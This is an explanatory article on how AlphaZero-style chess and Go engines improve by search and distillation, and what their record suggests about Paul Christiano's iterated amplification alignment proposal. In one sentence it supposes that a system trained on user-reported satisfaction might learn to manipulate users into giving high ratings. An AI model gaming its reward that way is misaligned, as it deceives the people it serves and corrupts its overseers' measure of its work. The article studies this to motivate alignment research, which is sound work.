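# Chess and Go engines as evidence on iterated amplification and distillation

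## Chess and Go engines and the alignment proposal compared with them

A chess or Go engine is a program that takes a board position and returns a move, usually with an estimate of who is winning. Since 2017, the strongest engines built around large neural networks have learned to play by repeating two steps. First, a slow search through possible continuations improves on the network's own judgement of a position. Training then adjusts the network to give the search's answer directly. The next search uses the adjusted network.

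Iterated amplification (IDA) is the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for training AI systems that stay aligned with human wishes as they grow more capable. It has the same structure as the training of these engines, and Christiano cited one of them as a proof of concept. Engine developers have now run this procedure for years, largely in public, and have measured a good deal about it. Their record shows how this sort of training behaves over long runs, but it doesn't directly test the alignment proposal, because a game's rules determine who won and most questions people care about have no such rules to settle them.

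### What an engine computes

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, normally 19 by 19, and capture stones by surrounding them. Each side scores a point for every intersection it occupies or surrounds. The second player typically gets 7.5 extra points, and the half point rules out a draw. Both Go and chess have too many possible positions for anyone to play well by listing them all. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on games and machine learning, puts the number for chess alone at around 10^47. An engine therefore has to evaluate positions without calculating to the end of the game. For decades, chess programmers wrote the rules for this by hand, assigning values to features such as a bishop or a safe king. Nobody found rules of thumb that worked well enough for Go, so engines had to learn to evaluate positions through machine learning.

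A modern network gives two outputs for each position. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, write this as

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

where *s* is the position and *θ* stands for the network's adjustable parameters. The first output, **p**, is the policy: a probability for each possible move. The second, *v*, is the value estimate, a prediction of the result in which a win counts as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A value of 0.2 could mean a 30 percent chance of winning, a 60 percent chance of drawing and a 10 percent chance of losing. An engine that simply plays the policy's most probable move is playing its raw policy. That takes a single pass through the network, a small fraction of a second.

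Search makes many passes on the same decision. The engine tries a promising move, then a promising reply, evaluates the resulting position, and then tries another line. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), the method in most of the engines below, uses the policy to choose which lines to extend and averages the value estimates it finds there. David Wu, who wrote the Go engine KataGo, explains in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* that trying the moves out reveals whether they lead to something favourable or whether the network had misjudged them. Search takes longer than using the raw policy alone. The engine that Silver and colleagues described searched about 80,000 chess positions a second, so at a minute a move it went through nearly five million positions, while the raw policy needs only one.

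The engine generates its training data through self-play, playing both sides and searching before every move. It starts with random parameters and the rules of the game. The rules determine the result of each game, so the result does not depend on any network's estimate. Training moves the value estimate towards that result and the policy towards the moves the search favoured. The updated network then plays the next games. One pass through search and training is a round, although rounds are more clearly separated in some engines than in others. In the earliest engine, a new network took over self-play only if it won more than 55 percent of its games against the best network so far. The engine's successor updated a single network continually.

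### Reading an Elo difference

Developers mostly report playing strength in Elo, a rating scale on which only differences carry meaning. If one player leads another by *D* points, the leader's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half, is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-D/400}}$$

A lead of 400 points gives an expected score of 10/11, or about 91 percent. The formula can also convert a score into a lead. Silver and colleagues report a 100-game chess match against the engine Stockfish in which their program won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That is a score of 64 percent, which corresponds to a lead of 100 points.

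The same rating gap can mean different things depending on the game and the opponents. Frequent draws in top-level chess compress its rating scale compared with Go's. An engine's rating can also be inflated if it plays only related engines. KataGo's developers warn that their ratings may be mildly inflated for this reason, since KataGo networks play only one another.

### The engines

In October 2017, Google's AI laboratory DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that plays only Go. Earlier versions of AlphaGo had first trained on human games, whereas AlphaGo Zero began with random play. Silver and Hassabis (2017) reported in *AlphaGo Zero* that after three days of training it won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. That December, AlphaZero applied nearly the same method to chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess), with a separately trained network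 for each. DeepMind released neither program, so most of what outsiders know in detail about the training loop comes from people who rebuilt it.

Two of the early rebuilds, ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero, play Go. *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) reports that Facebook's ELF OpenGo trained for about two weeks on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) and beat professional players. Leela Zero, started by the programmer Gian-Carlo Pascutto, trained for years on volunteers' computers. Both are now used mainly for comparison.

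KataGo, also a Go engine, greatly reduced the computing the loop needed. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, reported that it overtook ELF OpenGo's final network after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years against 74 for ELF OpenGo. Volunteers have continued the training in a public run since November 2020 and have contributed more than 95 million games. In August 2026 KataGo added its first transformers, the type of network behind large language models. Its play is superhuman by any ordinary standard, though perhaps by less than people assumed. In July 2026 the top-ranked professional Shin Jin-seo won a series against it with a head start of two stones, the first human to win one according to PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*.

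Gary Linscott, a co-author of Stockfish, began Lc0 (Leela Chess Zero) as a chess adaptation of Leela Zero. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Leela Chess Zero* describes its aim as building a strong chess engine modelled on AlphaZero, using distributed training. Development continues. *Lc0 Status Update*, a team report that Jung (2026) reposted on a German forum in April, describes interruptions to training since January, when a storage server went offline during a data-centre move.

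Stockfish, the strongest chess engine, uses alpha-beta search, which discards a line once another is provably better. For most of its history it evaluated positions with hand-written rules. Since 2020 it has used NNUE, a network designed to be small enough to run very fast on ordinary processors during the search. Stockfish searched 70 million positions a second in its 2017 match against AlphaZero, and Stockfish 18, from January 2026, can exceed 500 million on the best hardware. Its developers train the network on hundreds of billions of positions scored by a Leela network, rather than from scratch with the AlphaZero loop. The small, fast network thus learns to reproduce the evaluations of a large, slow one.

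### Iterated amplification, step by step

The alignment proposal starts from a difficulty with training signals, the measures of performance that a system learns from. A program can check who won a game of Go, and a person can check whether a photograph shows a cat. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) addresses tasks where neither kind of check works, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. It calls these tasks "beyond human scale", meaning that one person can neither do the work nor take in enough of it to judge someone else's. Developers tend to train systems for such tasks on a measurable substitute. For example, they might reward a system for the satisfaction its users report, and the system might then learn to manipulate users into giving high ratings.

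Iterated amplification is meant to supervise this kind of work by building the training signal from smaller judgements that people can make.

1. A person takes a question and breaks it into parts. In the example from OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), the task of defending a set of servers and routers becomes three smaller ones: consider attacks on the servers, consider attacks on the routers, and consider how the two might interact.
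2. Copies of the current model answer the parts.
3. The person combines their answers into an answer to the original question.
4. Training adjusts the model to give that combined answer directly, from the question alone.
5. The improved model replaces the old copies, and the cycle repeats.

Amplification means calling a model many times to get a better answer than one call gives. In the alignment proposal, a person does this by working with copies of the model, and an engine does it by searching. Distillation trains a network to give the slower, amplified system's answer by itself.

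At the start the model's answers are random and don't help the person, so the model can learn only what the person manages alone. Once the model has learned the simple answers, the person can use them to build slightly harder ones, which the model learns next. If each question splits into five parts and every distillation is perfect, then after six rounds the model gives in one step what would otherwise take 3,906 separate pieces of human work (1 + 5 + 25 + 125 + 625 + 3,125). Because human time is still expensive, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate how the person splits questions and combines answers, and let it generate most of the training data.

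The scheme makes the large assumptions that people can split hard tasks into clear pieces and do the smallest pieces themselves, and that a group of copies can outperform a single copy. The 2018 experiments tested the training process on toy problems with a hand-coded program in place of the person, so they did not test whether people can split tasks this way. The process also has no external measure of a good answer. The standard is implicit in how the person combines the pieces, which usually involves values as well as facts.

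### Christiano's comparison with AlphaGo Zero

Christiano published the comparison in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* on 19 October 2017, the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero. He wrote that the system "also happens to be a nice proof-of-concept of a promising alignment strategy."

AlphaGo Zero chooses each move by running 1,600 steps of MCTS, guided by its policy and value estimate, instead of playing the first move its policy proposes. Training teaches the policy to predict the move the search chose, so that it can reach the same decision without searching. But a better policy also improves the search, so by the time the policy can predict the old decisions, the search is making stronger ones. In Christiano's phrase, the policy "chases this moving target". Iterated amplification replaces the game network with a general question-answering model, and MCTS with some way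 of consulting that model many times.

Training settles only at a fixed point, where more search no longer changes the policy's answer. Christiano saw promise for alignment in this kind of training. An ordinary reinforcement learner maximises a reward function, and it is unclear where to get one that faithfully tracks what people care about. AlphaGo Zero instead repeatedly applies an improvement procedure to its own policy. If a procedure could make a model more capable while preserving its alignment, the same algorithm might produce a model that is very powerful and still aligned.

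Christiano said that using MCTS to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment, though letting a model that is already close to aligned "think longer" might. AlphaGo Zero was therefore evidence for a fairly narrow claim, that a network can learn from its own amplified judgement, round after round, and keep improving. It did demonstrate this for Go. Finding an amplification step that preserves alignment remained a research problem, which Christiano considered tractable. A year later, Christiano and colleagues wrote that the key difference is that the search in AlphaZero-style training optimises an external objective, which iterated amplification lacks.

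### What the engine record can inform

Games provide a good deal of evidence about learning and error, such as how much accuracy is lost when a network learns to imitate a search, but none about whether a training procedure preserves human values. A network that answers in one pass may be unable to reproduce everything that a search finds in thousands of passes. Developers can measure this loss by comparing how well the same network plays with and without search. In iterated amplification, the equivalent loss would be the gap between the answer that a person and many copies of the model work out together and the answer that the next model gives alone.

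A small loss per round might be harmless if later rounds repaired it, but serious if it accumulated, since each new search relies on the network from the previous round. Long training runs offer evidence on which happens. However, every finished game corrects an engine's value estimates against a real result, and a model answering questions about economic policy would get no such correction. Stable engines are therefore only mild reassurance for the alignment proposal, while engines that drifted despite this correction would be a strong warning.

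Some errors may never come up in training, because training on self-play games teaches a network mainly about the positions that arise in them. In the podcast interview that Go Magic adapted, Wu said that KataGo and nearly every other Go engine people could test misjudged groups of stones that loop back on themselves, partly because such groups are rare in the training games. When the search and the policy share a mistake, training has little to correct, and the system's training results look as if it has finished learning. People eventually caught KataGo's mistake because they could play the position out and count. They might not catch a similar mistake in work that nobody can judge directly.

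Finally, developers borrow from one another. Stockfish learns from positions scored by a Leela network, and in April 2026 KataGo began using a network trained by an outside group, along with that group's extra training data. Borrowing saves computation, but it may also pass on mistakes, and two engines that share a mistake will agree even though both are wrong. Anyone who uses one AI system to check another faces the same risk. Chess is unusual in that an endgame tablebase, a computed table of perfect results, can settle which engine is right in positions with few pieces.

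## How search makes a network play better, and by how much

An AlphaZero-type engine plays far better with search than without it, even though the network's parameters stay the same. The extra strength comes from how the search chooses further positions to evaluate and combines the results.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

MCTS builds a tree of positions. The current position is the root, and each legal move is a branch to the position that follows it, which has branches of its own. The tree grows by roughly one position per simulation (engine developers also say playout, rollout or visit). For every move *a* from a position *s* in the tree, the engine stores:

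- *N(s,a)*, the number of simulations that have passed through the move
- *W(s,a)*, the sum of the value estimates those simulations found
- *Q(s,a)* = *W(s,a)*/*N(s,a)*, the average of those estimates
- *P(s,a)*, the probability that the network's policy gave the move, known as the prior.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how AlphaGo Zero runs a simulation.

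1. Selection: starting at the root, the engine repeatedly follows the move with the highest score under the rule below, until it reaches a position that the network has not evaluated.
2. Expansion: it adds this position to the tree, with *N*, *W* and *Q* at zero for each legal move.
3. Evaluation: the network runs once on the new position, which gives the priors for the moves there and a value estimate. If the game is already over, the rules supply the result.
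4. Backup: the engine goes back along the path to the root. For each move on the path it adds one to *N*, adds the value to *W* and recalculates *Q*. The value changes sign at every step, because what is good for one player is bad for the other.

The selection rule is

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \left[ Q(s,a) + c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)} \right]$$

where arg max means the move that makes the expression largest, the sum runs over all legal moves *b* from *s*, and *c* is a constant. *Q* favours moves that have turned out well so far. The other term is a bonus for exploration, which starts in proportion to the prior, shrinks each time the engine tries the move and slowly grows while the engine tries others. If *c* is too low, the search overlooks alternatives. If it is too high, the search spreads itself thin and sees less far ahead. DeepMind did not publish its value. Tian, Ma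 and colleagues (2019), in *ELF OpenGo*, trained with 0.5, 1.5 and 5 and got the strongest play from 1.5.

After the last simulation, the engine turns the visit counts at the root *s*₀ into move probabilities:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{N(s_0,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s_0,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The temperature *τ* controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited move. For the first 30 moves of a self-play game, AlphaGo Zero used *τ* = 1, which makes the probabilities proportional to the visits and keeps the games varied. After that it used a temperature close to zero, so it played the most visited move. Visits are more reliable than *Q* alone because a single overly favorable evaluation can give a move a high *Q*, but a move gets many visits only if its average stays high as the search continues.

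### A search that overturns the network's favourite

Suppose a player has three legal moves, A, B and C, with priors of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. All values are from this player's point of view. Move A wins a pawn, and the network's value estimate for the resulting position is +0.2, but the opponent has a strong reply, and every simulation that looks past A to that reply returns −0.5. Move B is quiet and always returns +0.3, and C returns −0.2. Let *c* = 1, and let the square root be 1 on the first simulation, when there are no visits yet.

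| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move searched | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 | A | −0.5 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.42 | 0.14 | B | +0.3 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.17 | B | +0.3 |
| 10 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.30 | A | −0.5 |
| 17 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.40 | C | −0.2 |

The search tries A twice, finds the reply and switches to B, where it stays through simulation 9. By then A's exploration bonus has grown enough for the search to try A once more, which confirms that the move is bad. After ten simulations, A has three visits, B has seven and C has none, so the engine plays B. The search doesn't try C until the seventeenth simulation because the network gave it such a low prior.

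The network produced every number in this example, including those the search used to reject the network's first choice. The network misjudged the position after A but correctly judged the position after the reply, perhaps because the damage was visible on the board by then. Search helps a lot when a move's consequences are easier to evaluate than the move itself. It also helps whenever a line reaches the end of the game, because the rules then determine the result and no estimate is needed.

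### Alpha-beta search in Stockfish

Stockfish looks a certain number of moves ahead, evaluates the final positions, and works backward assuming each player picks their best move, rather than averaging the evaluations. Alpha-beta search gets the same answer as checking every line but skips those that cannot change the result. Suppose the engine has established that one move guarantees White an even game, and then finds that a second move has a reply that wins a piece for Black. It can drop the second move at once, because Black would choose a different reply only if it were even worse for White.

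This saves a lot of work when the engine looks at good moves first. With 30 legal moves per turn, there are about 656 billion ways to play the next eight turns. In the best case, alpha-beta evaluates about 1.6 million of the resulting positions. Chess programmers have put much effort into move ordering and other ways to reduce the search. *Learning to Play* includes an exercise in measuring how much such enhancements add to Sunfish, a small chess program that uses several of them. One is iterative deepening, which searches one move deep, then two, and so on, using each pass to order the moves for the next. Another is the transposition table, which stores results for positions that the search may reach again through a different order of moves.

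Alpha-beta search can work with a much weaker evaluation because it plays out exchanges of pieces before evaluating the position. Counting pieces is misleading halfway through a series of captures but reasonable once the captures are over. A simple evaluation is also fast, which let Stockfish search many more positions per second than AlphaZero. This approach never worked well in Go, which has up to 362 choices per turn and games that typically last hundreds of moves.

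Alpha-beta is more vulnerable to a single large evaluation error, though. Its score comes from one position at the end of one line, so if the evaluation badly overrates that position, the whole error reaches the root, whereas MCTS would average it with other estimates. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than Stockfish did, and questioned the common belief that alpha-beta was inherently better for chess. But Stockfish still used a hand-written evaluation, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of the search method from that of the evaluation's quality.

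### When search improves a policy

Researchers call a procedure policy improvement if it takes a way of playing and returns a better one. Oren, Vadocz and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Optimal Policy Improvement*, give the standard definition. Write *V*^π(*s*) for the result a player can expect from position *s* when following policy π. A procedure *I* improves policies if, for every policy that is not already optimal,

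$$V^{I(\pi)}(s) \ge V^{\pi}(s) \text{ for every } s$$

with a strict improvement in at least one position. The simplest example is to work out exactly how well each move would do if the old policy played the rest of the game, and then to shift probability towards the better moves. Oren and colleagues also explain why looking further ahead helps. If a procedure may change the policy only in a limited set of positions, the best it can do is to solve the smaller game made up of those positions, using the old policy's values for whatever lies beyond. A search tree is roughly such a smaller game. This holds exactly only if the values at its edge are exact and play cannot leave the set and come back.

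If moves A, B and C in the example above are really worth −0.5, +0.3 and −0.2, picking moves according to the priors gives an expected value of −0.23. Picking them according to the visit counts after ten simulations raises it to +0.06.

In practice, MCTS usually suggests a better move than the network would choose without search, but ordinary MCTS does not guarantee this. The introduction to Dwarkesh Podcast's *Eric Jang*, an interview with a robotics researcher who rebuilt AlphaGo, therefore overstates the case when it says that MCTS "suggests a strictly better action every single move". If the search in the example had stopped after two simulations, both visits would have gone to A, and the expected result would have been −0.5, worse than with no search. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) notes that AlphaZero does not guarantee improvement when the number of simulations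 is small, and describes a variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, that addresses this. The variant draws a random sample of candidate moves at the root, guided by the policy, divides the simulations among them and eliminates the weaker candidates in stages. It also builds the improved policy from the moves' estimated values rather than from visit counts. According to *Unitary Synthesis of Clifford+T Circuits with Reinforcement Learning* (2024), its guarantee of improvement holds only if the value estimates at the root are accurate.

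More simulations reduce the random errors in value estimates but not the errors that the estimates share. Suppose each value estimate behind a move is off by a random amount of typical size 0.4, independently of the rest. The average of 400 such estimates is then off by only about 0.02, because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of estimates. If all 400 are also too high by 0.3, for instance because the network overvalues a feature that the positions have in common, the average is too high by 0.3 as well. A shared error does little harm if it raises the value of every move equally, since the order of the moves stays the same, but it does harm when it affects one move and not the others. In the earlier example, if the −0.5 after the opponent's reply were such a mistake and A were really worth +0.6, the ten simulations would have lowered the expected result from 0.43 to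 0.39.

Oren and colleagues' improved procedure addresses random errors by giving less weight to a move's apparent advantage when the estimate behind it is more uncertain. It raised performance overall in tests that included chess and 9×9 Go. The procedure assumes that errors are independent and average zero. They found this kind of model reasonable for the errors that remained in their own MCTS experiments, but the procedure cannot correct a mistake shared across a whole branch of the tree.

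Go engines make similar mistakes in ladders, which are forced sequences of threatened captures that can run across the whole board. The result often depends on a stone at the far end. Beginners learn to read ladders early. Tian and colleagues tested their engine on 100 ladder positions throughout its training and found that raising the search from 1,600 to 6,400 simulations generally reduced the mistakes but did not eliminate them.

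### What the visit counts approximate

The selection rule was a handmade formula that worked, and for some years nobody had a good account of what it optimised. Grill and colleagues provided one in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020). They showed that the visit counts approximately solve this problem:

$$\bar{\pi} = \arg\max_{y} \left[ \sum_a Q(s,a)\,y(a) - \lambda_N\,\mathrm{KL}(P, y) \right], \qquad \lambda_N = c\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{|A|+N}$$

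Here *y* is any set of probabilities over the moves, *N* is the total number of simulations from the position and |*A*| is the number of legal moves. The sum is the expected value of playing according to *y*. The KL divergence measures how far *y* departs from the network's prior *P*, so the second part penalizes that departure. The weight λ falls roughly as one over the square root of *N*. With three legal moves and *c* = 1, it is 0.24 after ten simulations and 0.03 after a thousand. The policy therefore stays close to the prior after a short search, while after a long one it depends almost entirely on the values the search has found.

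The visit counts lag behind the exact solution when there are few simulations. After ten simulations in the three-move example, the exact solution gives A, B and C about 22, 72 and 6 percent, whereas the visits give 30, 70 and 0. A's early visits still count in full even though the search has since refuted it. Grill and colleagues also note that small budgets make the probabilities coarse, with ten visits allowing only steps of a tenth, and that a move the search never tries gets no chance to improve.

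The test used MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, which learns a model of the game instead of using its rules. In the video game Ms. Pac-Man, which allows at most 18 actions, the test compared standard MuZero with a version that used the exact solution throughout. With 50 simulations per move, the two did about equally well. With five, both did worse, but the exact version learned faster and ended up clearly ahead. The gap closed at around 24 simulations. Most of the benefit at five simulations came from training the network on the exact solution, so visit counts from a very short search are poor training targets.

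### The measured gain

Silver and colleagues entered AlphaGo Zero in a tournament twice, once with search and once using only its raw network. With search, at five seconds a move on four of Google's specialised chips, it rated 5,185 Elo. The raw network rated 3,055, slightly below the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 using search and 176 GPUs. By the Elo formula, a gap of 2,130 points means the raw network should win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. No match could confirm that directly, so the estimate is based on results against players rated between the two.

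Other developers have measured how much additional search helps an engine that already searches. Tian and colleagues played the final ELF OpenGo network against itself, giving one side twice as many simulations, at budgets from 800 to 25,600 per move. The side with the larger budget won 80 to 90 percent of its games as White but only 55 to 75 percent as Black, and doubling gave Black almost no advantage at the largest budgets. White's 7.5-point bonus may matter a great deal at this level, so White's results probably overstate the benefit of search and Black's probably understate it. The midpoints of the two ranges average 75 percent, which corresponds to a gain of 191 Elo, close to the roughly 200 Elo per doubling they report. They saw a similar gain when the two sides used different networks.

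KataGo's developers estimate, as a rule of thumb for users, that each doubling of speed is worth "somewhere around 150-250 Elo". They rate their networks at equal numbers of simulations, which favours large, slow networks, and users can apply the estimate to correct for speed on their own hardware.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the most detailed recent figures for chess. Braun trained a small AlphaZero-style network in two and a half days on eight GPUs, then tested the finished network at five search budgets against an older version of Stockfish limited to a fixed number of positions per move. Each rating comes from 100 games against whichever of two Stockfish settings gave the closer match. The last column divides the rating gain over the row above by the number of times the search budget doubled, counting the raw policy as one search.

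| Searches per move | Elo | 95% interval | Gain per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw policy | 1,658 | 1,608 to 1,710 | |
| 100 | 2,456 | 2,400 to 2,512 | 120 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 | 2,875 to 2,977 | 141 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 | 3,065 to 3,163 | 57 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 | 3,206 to 3,297 | 41 |

Search added 1,593 points in all, most of them in the first thousand searches. The difference between 120 and 141 is not meaningful, because the two Stockfish settings gave ratings more than 100 points apart at 100 and 1,000 searches. That discrepancy is much too small to explain the later slowdown. But the deeper searches also evaluated up to 16 lines in parallel, which can make a search slightly less efficient, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of searching more.

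The strongest chess engines may gain even less. In a computer chess forum post, *I wonder what is the thinking game that engines earn most elo*, Blass says that doubling the speed used to add about 70 Elo and now adds almost nothing. This is an experienced observer's impression, given without data, but it is consistent with strong engines mostly drawing their games.

These numbers can be compared with the gains from repeated guessing. If two players draw random numbers and the higher best number wins, a player with twice as many draws as the other wins two times in three, which is a lead of 120 Elo. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses the same relation, stated as exactly 400 Elo for every tenfold increase in computing, to judge whether AI agents use extra computing better than independent retries would. The Go engines do better than repeated guessing, while Braun's chess engine roughly matches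 it up to a thousand searches and then falls well short.

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, found the same two-in-three pattern in Hex, a simple board game in which players try to connect opposite sides, but there it applied to computing spent on training. When Jones varied the number of positions that trained networks searched from 1 to 512, their strength followed an S-shaped curve that levelled off. Each tenfold increase in training computing let a network play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

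### Why the figures do not share a scale

The gains from search of 2,130 points in Go and 1,593 in chess were measured on different scales, so they don't establish how much search is worth in each game. AlphaGo Zero's scale was anchored to older Go programs and to matches against two human professionals. Silver and colleagues included the human results because self-play would otherwise have inflated the ratings. Braun's scale comes from someone else's published calibration of Stockfish at fixed search limits, and the intervals in the table leave out any error in that calibration. ELF OpenGo's 200 points come from a network playing itself, where the longer search may cover everything the opponent's search covers and more. Draws also compress chess ratings, which makes them harder to compare with Go ratings.

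The amount of search differs too. AlphaGo Zero probably ran thousands of simulations in its five seconds on four chips, while ELF OpenGo's figure starts at 800 and doesn't measure the step from no search to some. Each extra doubling tends to add less, at least in chess and Hex, so the average gain per doubling over the whole range will usually exceed the gain from the last doublings. The benefit also depends on the game. In *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues varied the amount of search for trained MuZero networks. They found a much larger benefit in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man and suggested that planning helps most where precision matters.

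"Without search" can mean different things. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tests AlphaZero and Lc0 both by playing the policy's top move and by evaluating the position after every legal move and choosing the best. The second method takes dozens of evaluations and is a search one move deep. The gain from search also depends on the network. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) describes a recent Lc0 network as playing at grandmaster level on its policy alone, so search can improve it less than it improved Braun's much weaker raw policy.

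Search does not make up for a weak network, either, because a better network gives the search better lines to follow and better estimates to average. Braun trained smaller networks to imitate larger ones and gave both the same number of searches. In one comparison, the larger network's lead grew from 176 Elo at 25 searches to 258 at 250. For the final version of the engine, the lead was 417 Elo at 10,000 searches and 378 at 100,000, a change well within the margin of error.

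## How search results are trained into a network

An AlphaZero-type engine keeps one training example for every position in its self-play games. The example consists of the position *s*, the search probabilities **π**, and the game's result *z* for the player to move, on the same scale from −1 to +1 as the value estimate. Training then moves the network's policy **p** closer to **π** and its value estimate *v* closer to *z*.

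### The loss function

A loss function measures how far a network's outputs are from their targets. Silver and colleagues trained AlphaGo Zero to minimise

$$\ell = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^\top \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

AlphaZero, as Silver and colleagues describe it, uses the same formula. The constant *c* here is unrelated to the one in the search rule.

The second term, −Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*), trains the policy. It is the cross-entropy between the search's probabilities π and the network's probabilities *p*, and it is smallest when they are equal. In the three-move example above, the network gave A, B and C probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and ten simulations turned these into 0.3, 0.7 and 0. The term is 1.00 here and would fall to 0.61 if the network matched the search exactly. A training step raises the probability of B and lowers the other two. Because the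 term doesn't include the result of the game, training makes the policy more likely to play the move the search settles on even if that move loses.

The first term trains the value estimate on the results of games. Squared error is smallest at the average, so the best *v* for a type of position is the average result of the games that passed through it. If the player to move wins 60 percent of them and loses the rest, the best estimate is 0.2. The average squared error is still 0.96, and training cannot reduce it because the same type of position leads to both results.

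The last term penalises large parameters. It discourages the network from fitting accidents of its training examples and carries no information about the game.

The value estimate predicts the result when both sides play with search, not the result of perfect play or of play by the raw policy. Silver and colleagues describe the procedure as policy iteration, in which search improves the policy and the results of self-play evaluate the improved version. These results are not fully independent of the network's value estimates, because AlphaGo Zero resigned a game when the search's value fell below a threshold.

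### Game results and search values as targets

Game results are a noisy target. Every position in a game gets the same result, with the sign flipped between players, so if a player makes a hundred good moves and then loses by making one terrible one, all of them are recorded as losing. AlphaGo Zero's three-day run drew about 1.4 billion training positions, counting repeats, from 4.9 million games, so it had only 4.9 million separate results to learn from.

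The search offers another target, *q*, which is the average of the value estimates it found and is available for every position. Developers at Oracle tried training *v* on *q*. In *Understanding Training against Q as Knowledge Distillation* (2018), the Lc0 developer Cyanogenoid compares this to knowledge distillation, in which a "student" network learns to match the outputs of a stronger "teacher". The teacher is normally a separate, larger network, but here it is the student itself, evaluated 800 times in a search.

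Which target is more accurate depends on the number of games. Suppose a type of position is worth 0.2 in a game without draws. A single result has a root-mean-square error of about 0.98, but the errors cancel over many games. Suppose also that *q* is always 0.1 too high because the network overrates something these positions have in common. With ten independent games, the average result is typically off by 0.31, so *q* is the better target. With about a hundred games, the two are equally good. With a thousand, the average result is typically off by only 0.03, while *q* is still off by 0.1. Results are unbiased for the play that produced them, so more data brings the network closer to the truth about that play, but it cannot remove a mistake that the search repeats every time.

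Cyanogenoid therefore favours a mixture. The target can be written as

$$t = \lambda q + (1-\lambda) z$$

where λ is the weight on the search's value, and the post suggests a plain average, λ = 0.5. One reason is that *q* might otherwise enter "a positive feedback loop to nonsensical values". The other is the horizon effect, which means that a search of limited length can miss whatever lies just beyond it.

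In a simplified case, suppose the network overrates a type of position by *e*, the search returns the same error, and training fits the target exactly. After one round the error is λ*e*. With λ = 1 it never shrinks, while with λ = 0.5 an error of 0.3 falls below 0.01 in five rounds. A search can also enlarge the error, because it spends most of its simulations on moves that the network rates highly, including those it overrates. If each search enlarges the error by a fifth, training on *q* alone makes it grow by a fifth each round, while training with λ = 0.5 still cuts it by 40 percent. Iterated amplification has no *z*, so it is closest to the λ = 1 case, although a person helps produce its targets.

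Cyanogenoid's experiments tested ordinary distillation between two networks, using a fixed collection of computer chess games. The teacher needed about 16 times as much computation as the student. On the policy loss, where lower is better, the teacher scored 1.496 and a small network trained without it scored 1.591. With the teacher's help, the same small network scored 1.546, closing nearly half the gap. When teacher and student were the same size, the student learned much faster but finished no better, and perhaps slightly worse. A search can serve as a teacher because it makes better judgements than the network it calls. These experiments support that reasoning, but they didn't test *q* as a target inside a self-play loop.

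### What a training example leaves out

AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 simulations to choose each move, but its network is trained to predict only the resulting move probabilities and the game's final result. The training data leaves out the search tree, including the replies that led the search to favor a different move.

In the three-move example, the search rejected A because the opponent had a strong reply. The training example gives A a probability of 0.3 but doesn't contain the reply, so nothing in it shows which feature of the position before A makes the move bad. The network might learn to recognise the reply in advance, or it might learn that moves like A tend to be bad in similar positions, which will sometimes be wrong. The position after A becomes a training example only if a game reaches it, which happens less often as the policy learns to avoid A.

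The probabilities also leave out differences that the search recorded. A move with few visits might be a blunder or only slightly worse than the best move. Move C got no visits in ten simulations, so its target is zero, and training treats it like a move that the search examined and refuted.

Distillation lets one part of a network benefit from what another part has learned. Haque, Wei and Müller (2022), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, tested Lc0 on chess endgames with three or four pieces, where tablebases give the right answer. In one position, moving the queen to g1 wins and moving it to a1 only draws. The policy slightly preferred the drawing move, 0.107 to 0.097. The value estimate distinguished the moves much better, at 0.35 after the winning move and 0.01 after the other, so the search switched to the winning move within a few simulations. If such a position came up in self-play,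 the visit counts would train the policy to prefer the winning move, which the value estimate already favored.

Longer calculations seem harder to train into a network. AlphaGo Zero learned ladders, which are long capturing sequences, much later in training than other basic Go knowledge. Silver and colleagues call this surprising but don't explain it. One plausible reason is that a network answering in one pass has to work out the whole sequence at once.

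Iterated amplification discards the same kind of information. A model could learn to give the combined answer without learning the decomposition that justified it.

### Lc0's T and J networks

Lc0's main networks come from long self-play training runs and are called T networks after the runs' names, such as T40 and T60. A run can take up to half a year, and the quality of its games rises slowly. Even-numbered runs were the main attempts at maximum strength, while odd-numbered runs tested ideas on much smaller networks.

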